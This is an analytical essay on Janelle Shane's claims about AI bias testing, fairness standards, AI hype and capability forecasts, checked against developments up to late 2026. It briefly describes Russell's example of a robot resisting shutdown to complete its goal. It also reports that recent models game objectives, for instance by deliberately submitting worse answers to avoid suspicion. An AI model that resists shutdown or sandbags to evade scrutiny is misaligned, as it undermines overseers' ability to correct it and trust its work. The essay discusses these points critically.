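Shane starts by assuming that a program trained on human decisions has copied human faults. She told the University of Colorado Boulder podcast that these programs can't make moral decisions by themselves. Her remedy is for the company to run thousands of test cases through the program and compare the results for different groups. If it finds a bias, it can correct the training data and retrain the program, or drop the program if that doesn't work, as Amazon did. The advantage is that nobody has to understand how the program reaches its decisions.

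Here is how it might go for an invented loan program.

1. An auditor submits 10,000 applications, half from group A and half from group B. The program approves 3,000 from A, or 60 percent, and 2,000 from B, or 40 percent.
2. With this many applications, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 percentage points. With ten applications from each group, six approvals against four would mean almost nothing.
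3. The gap might still reflect differences in income or debt. The auditor therefore resubmits B's applications with only the ZIP codes changed, to ones where mostly A's members live. Approvals rise from 2,000 to 2,600, so the ZIP codes account for 12 of the 20 points.
4. The auditor looks for the source of the other 8 points by changing other details, such as the college.
5. The company edits the past decisions so that both groups have equal approvals, trains the program again, and repeats the test with new applications.

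The last step is the most open to dispute. Shane suggested it to Penumbric for cases where "we know that in a fair world" the two groups would have received equal numbers of approvals. But equal approval rates are only one standard of fairness. Another is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in either group. A third is that approved borrowers should repay at the same rate in both groups.

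These standards can conflict. Suppose that 3,000 of A's 5,000 applicants would repay a loan, but only 2,000 of B's 5,000. A program that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, so its approval rates would be 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B, the same as the biased program's. To bring both rates to 50 percent, it would have to refuse 500 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 500 people in B who would default. Reliable applicants would then have an 83 percent chance of a loan in A and a 100 percent chance in B, and a fifth of B's approved borrowers would default on loans that did not help them.

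That doesn't settle the matter in favor of the 60 and 40 percent, because repayment can also reflect past unfairness. If the bank used to charge B's members higher interest, some of them defaulted for that reason, and equal approvals may be the better target. Shane's test is still needed because all of these standards require somebody to compare outcomes. But it can't show which standard is right, so the correction she proposed needs a separate argument.

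### Should the law require it?

Shane did not expect companies to do all this voluntarily. She told VentureBeat that services for testing programs already existed, but many companies "just plain don't" use them. Firms were selling résumé sorters much like Amazon's without publishing any figures on bias. She wanted a "top-down requirement" that such programs pass a standardized vetting process to show they were not harmful, or at least not as harmful as they could be. She was encouraged to see governments stepping in, especially the European Parliament.

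Some companies answer that a person reviews the program's decisions. Shane pointed out that this is circular when the program got its bias from people, and she replied, "show me the data".

Her proposal was only a sketch, and it is harder to carry out than it sounds because fairness standards conflict. If each company may choose its own standard, a lender can pick one its program already meets. A common standard would prevent that, but lawmakers would then have to decide what counts as fair in lending, and perhaps decide differently for hiring.

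Language models have made bias harder to see. Shane told Scientific American that fine-tuning, the extra training companies give a model to improve its behavior, had smoothed away "a lot of the surface nastiness". She said it had not changed the data the model first learned from, and the bias was "still measurable". She gave no measurements in the interview, but the distinction is sensible. A model can learn not to insult women and still rate their résumés slightly lower, and nobody would notice by reading its answers one at a time. Her own test suits this problem because an auditor can submit the same résumé thousands of times under different names and compare the scores.

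## Was she right about the gap between what AI is said to do and what it can do?

Shane's complaint about companies that call their software unbiased was part of a broader complaint that people often sell AI as more capable than it is. She thought this was easier to do because the term "AI" covers both film robots and spam filters.

Her example for Penumbric was a company that uses AI to decide who deserves a loan. Someone who pictures a superhuman mind will assume the AI decides well, perhaps better than a person would. The real program is more like a spreadsheet that weighs some variables, and it uses the same sort of technology as a spam filter. Most people have seen a spam filter make a mistake, so they would probably trust the loan program less if they knew this.

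### People and puppets

Some products sold as AI had no AI in them and forwarded requests to remote workers, which looks much the same from the outside. Shane told Penumbric that companies had got into trouble over this because customers didn't know that people could see their data. Workers reported coming across strangers' Social Security numbers and bank details. Customers also swore at people who were trying to help them, mistaking them for bots. Shane didn't mind people playing around with bots, but she wanted it to be "crystal clear" whether a bot or a person was answering.

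She also described a humanoid robot that had become a citizen of Saudi Arabia and answered deep questions about humanity. This must be Sophia, made by Hanson Robotics. According to Shane, people who worked on the robot would cheerfully say that it was a scripted puppet and that everyone knew this. But she had sat through lectures where people worried that general AI had already arrived and that the robot deserved rights.

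It is hard to say how common such fakery was. When VentureBeat brought up human-faked AI and asked how widespread the problem was, Shane said "pretty pervasive". But the examples she gave were of real AI with untested claims, namely résumé sorters whose makers had published no figures on bias.

### The 40 percent

Shane's book includes an estimate that 40 percent of European startups claiming to develop AI in 2019 "didn't use any at all", according to *Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go*, an April 2020 review in The Christian Science Monitor.

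The figure comes from *The State of AI 2019*, a report by the London investment firm MMC Ventures, but the original finding is weaker. MMC looked individually at 2,830 supposed AI startups in 13 European countries. In 1,580 of them, it found evidence of AI that was "material to a company's value proposition", meaning that it mattered to what the company offered customers. MMC called this approximately 60 percent, though it is nearer 56. It found no such evidence for the other 1,250 companies, or 44 percent.

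MMC did not show that those 1,250 companies used no AI. A company that used machine learning only to filter its email could be among them, and so could one that used AI heavily but said little about it in public. Barclays (2019) worded the finding more carefully when it announced the report, saying that 40 percent showed "little evidence of AI".

Some of the startups had not claimed to be AI companies. The Quint, relaying a report in Forbes, says that third-party websites were often responsible for the label. The startups had a reason not to correct it, though, since HEC Paris puts the funding advantage of an AI label at 15 to 50 percent. The MMC report is therefore good evidence that the label had spread far beyond the companies where AI mattered, but it doesn't show that two in five founders were lying.

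### Worms, fire and Skynet

Shane's rule of thumb for separating real ability from hype was that the narrower the task, the smarter AI seems. On Science Friday she said that AI had astonished people at chess and Go with "really beautiful strategies", while folding laundry was in many ways much harder. A laundry robot has to handle whatever is in the basket, without the fixed pieces and rules of chess.

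She estimated that the AI of 2019 had about the computing power of an earthworm. Her principles, listed in a book extract published by Outlook Business, include that AI has "the approximate brainpower of a worm" and that it is dangerous because it is "not smart enough", rather than because it is too clever. When Flatow asked whether people should fear AI that outsmarts them and takes over, she agreed with the researchers who didn't expect such AI "in our lifetimes", and added, "Probably not even close." A year later she told Penumbric that it might be many decades or many hundreds of years away. She was relieved about this, because she thought it would be unfair to create a self-aware being for profit or research.

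Readers sometimes thanked her for curing them of their fear of Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. She told Neely-Cohen that AI is a tool like fire, with no "internal directive to kill the humans", and that it can do good or harm depending on how people use it.

She gave two reasons for expecting simple AI to last. The first was that people underrate brains. They compare the number of human neurons with the number of artificial ones, although a single human neuron does the work of several artificial neurons and also takes part in chemical signaling that nobody fully understands. The second was that people are bad at guessing which tasks are hard. They admire chess because educated people play it, so they are amazed when a computer wins. They also wrongly assume that, because answering the phone pays little, a computer could easily do it.

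The argument about brains shows how hard it would be to copy one. It is much weaker evidence of how hard it is to do the same tasks another way, since chess programs were beating champions long before anyone understood how a champion's brain works. The earthworm comparison has a similar weakness, because it is based on size, the kind of comparison Shane warned against, and AI models were growing fast. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced less than seven months after her book came out, had 175 billion adjustable connections, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

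Shane is right that people misjudge which tasks are hard for a computer. For the same reason, she and everyone else should also distrust their sense that something is many decades away.

### Does smarter AI mean less danger?

If AI is dangerous because it isn't smart enough, making it smarter should make it safer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued nearly the opposite in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, four weeks before Shane's book.

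Like Shane, Russell starts with a machine that pursues the objective people gave it rather than the one they meant. Any objective people write down will probably leave out something they care about. A weak machine can do only limited damage with a bad objective because it finds few ways to pursue it, but a more capable one finds more, including extreme ones its makers never thought to rule out.

Such a machine may also resist correction. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so if it is clever enough it has a reason to stop them, even without a wish to live or a dislike of people. This is a good answer to the comparison with fire, which also has no directive to kill but doesn't plan how to stop people from putting it out.

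Russell wasn't replying to Shane, and nobody who shares his worry seems to have published a reply to her. The two agree that machines follow instructions literally. They mainly disagree about how soon a machine could be capable enough for the argument to matter. If Shane had been right that this was centuries away, she could reasonably have told her readers to worry about loan programs first.

The evidence since then favors Russell on the direction of the effect. Recent models that game their objectives do so in ways that evolved robots couldn't, such as deliberately handing in a worse answer to avoid suspicion. This is far less serious than the end of humanity, and it doesn't prove that Russell's worst case will happen. But it does mean that "not smart enough" described the AI of 2019 better than it predicted later AI.

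### The horse with four eyes

Shane's best example of a fluent program producing nonsense comes from an October 2020 interview with Penumbric. She said a text generator could do well on trivia, such as the name of the first US president, and then answer that a horse has four eyes, "two on the outside and two on the inside." Another answer was three, with one at the back. The interview doesn't name the program, but the date and the description fit GPT-3. She had this kind of mistake in mind when she said that such a program is "rewarded for sounding right."

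The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen raised a problem with tests like this in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020). A language model continues whatever text it gets. If the text reads like the start of a joke, a silly answer is a good continuation, even if the model would have answered a serious prompt correctly. A correct answer can show that a model knows something, but a wrong one may only show that the prompt was bad. Gwern was discussing GPT-3 tests in general, not Shane's.

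Chance matters too, because these programs pick their words partly at random. Suppose GPT-3 would answer "two" 90 percent of the time. Someone who asked ten times would still have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and a humorist would naturally publish that one. To measure what the model could do, Shane would have had to ask many times, with several prompts, and count all the answers.

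Gwern's argument can be pushed too far, since anyone who believes a model is capable can always blame the prompt when it fails. Fixing the prompts before the test avoids this. Learning that the program could have given the right answer also doesn't much help a customer who got a wrong one. The argument fits Shane's explanation better than it first appears to. If a model answers wrongly because a wrong answer suits the tone of the question, it is producing text that sounds right, as she said.

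In her other example, Shane said that the program might claim that whales evolved 50 million years ago, when the real figure was "more like 10 million", and that only someone who knew about whales would notice. But fossils put the earliest whales at roughly 50 million years ago, so the claim she gave as an error was correct. The example is still a good illustration of her point that small factual errors are hard to spot.

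Chatbots still pass on falsehoods. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes an experiment with an invented skin condition, bixonimania, which several popular chatbots treated as real. But developers no longer train models only to predict text. They also reward them for correct answers where a computer can check them, as in mathematics and programming.

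### Her expectations in late 2026

Shane told Gizmodo in 2019 that AI would become "an increasingly sophisticated tool" that still needed people to use it and edit its output. Professional translators, for example, already used it for first drafts. She expected many specialized programs, each getting better at its own task, such as a phone camera that composes the picture for you.

People do use AI for first drafts, but AI did not remain a set of specialized programs. Willison (2026) quotes Robin Sloan's argument that "generality has been achieved". Earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo could do only what they were trained to do, while language models are useful for a vast range of things beyond predicting text. Shane's forecast that AI would stay narrow for the foreseeable future was wrong. Whether language models count as human-level AI depends on how strict the standard is, but her "not even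 close" in our lifetimes now looks far too confident.

Some of the entries below describe the AI of the time rather than predict its future, but Shane offered them as signs of limits that would last.

| Task | What Shane said | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent long text | Stories drift as if in a dream (2019) | No longer a general limit |
| Asking clarifying questions | People can do this, and AI solves the wrong problem instead (2019) | Chatbots can do it |
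| One system coordinating many | "Hard to build" (2020) | Built |
| Answering phones | Computers do it badly (2020) | In use, with mixed results |
| Laundry | Much harder than chess or Go (2019) | Robots can fold clothes, but few homes have one |
| Content moderation | AI won't solve it (2020) | Not solved |

Shane recorded one of these changes herself. In an AI Weirdness post from about May 2024, she described asking ChatGPT for a picture of a tyrannosaurus hidden inside a closed box. ChatGPT asked which details should suggest that the dinosaur was there, a question she called "completely reasonable". It then passed the job to a separate image generator, so it was also coordinating another program in a small way.

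A much larger case came in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, though credit for the method is disputed. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof, which would have failed if the text had drifted like a dream.

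The everyday tasks have gone more slowly. In 2024 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, but a demonstration of one chore is far short of a butler's work. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia apologized for cutting 45 customer service jobs after it introduced a voice bot, and said it still needed them. That is only one bank, and voice bots may have improved in the more than a year since. Content moderation is hard partly because people disagree about what should come down, and a better program can't settle that disagreement.

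*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) offers a better dividing line than Shane's. It describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be reliably checked, and on open-ended ones. In 2019 this distinction was hard to tell apart from her rule about narrow tasks, because chess and Go are both narrow and easy to score. A proof of a major theorem can draw on many areas of mathematics, so it is not narrow in the way chess is, but a computer can still check every step.

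Shane came close to this idea later. In SmartBrief's *Giraffes and Rulers and Onesies, Oh My!*, an interview from 2023 or later, she calls protein folding a good use of AI because the field is constrained and "testing is built in". Her point about testing has held up better than her point about constraint. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on its capabilities. On that view, there can be a gap between what AI can do and what it changes, even when the claims about its abilities are true.

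### How her view moved

Shane noticed early on that parts of her book were becoming outdated. She told VentureBeat that her book's concern about facial recognition was that it didn't work, but "now it kind of works, and that's also a problem." The title of her December 2020 NeurIPS talk, *Farewell to Fart: Working with generated text in the age of huge neural nets*, suggests that she thought the era of garbled words was ending. A May 2021 podcast interview, *Janelle Shane on the Weirdness of AI*, has only a short written description.

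By March 2023 she was criticizing fluent chatbots. In Marketplace's *With modern chatbots, AI weirdness reaches new heights*, she called them a solution "in search of an application" and said companies were releasing them because their competitors were. She said a chatbot used as a search engine would find an answer "whether or not it actually exists". She preferred uses where a person checks the output, such as suggesting replies that a customer service agent can accept or ignore. She also mentioned the problems chatbots caused for other people, including teachers faced with generated essays and the magazine *Clarkesworld*, which had closed to submissions after a flood of generated stories.

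Shane's undated interview with Scientific American probably appeared in 2024 or early 2025. It mentions a giraffe born in 2023 and, in an editor's brackets, Gemini, the name Google gave its chatbot in February 2024. A special edition reprinted the interview in 2025. Shane called progress since her early experiments "incremental", but said "there have sure been a lot of increments". She thought AI still made the same kinds of mistakes as it had at the beginning. She admitted that she hadn't foreseen a market for unreliable text, such as AI-generated mushroom guides with dangerous advice.

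Shane concluded that generative AI is the wrong tool wherever a correct answer matters, because it is trained to sound correct. That was sensible advice about using chatbots to look up facts, but it is too broad for 2026. A correct answer matters as much in a mathematical proof as anywhere, but a separate program can catch the errors there.

Shane seems not to have published a new forecast in 2026. Her blog post of 6 November, *Laser Light Cannon* (Shane, 2026), reviews a laser from the cartoon *Steven Universe*.
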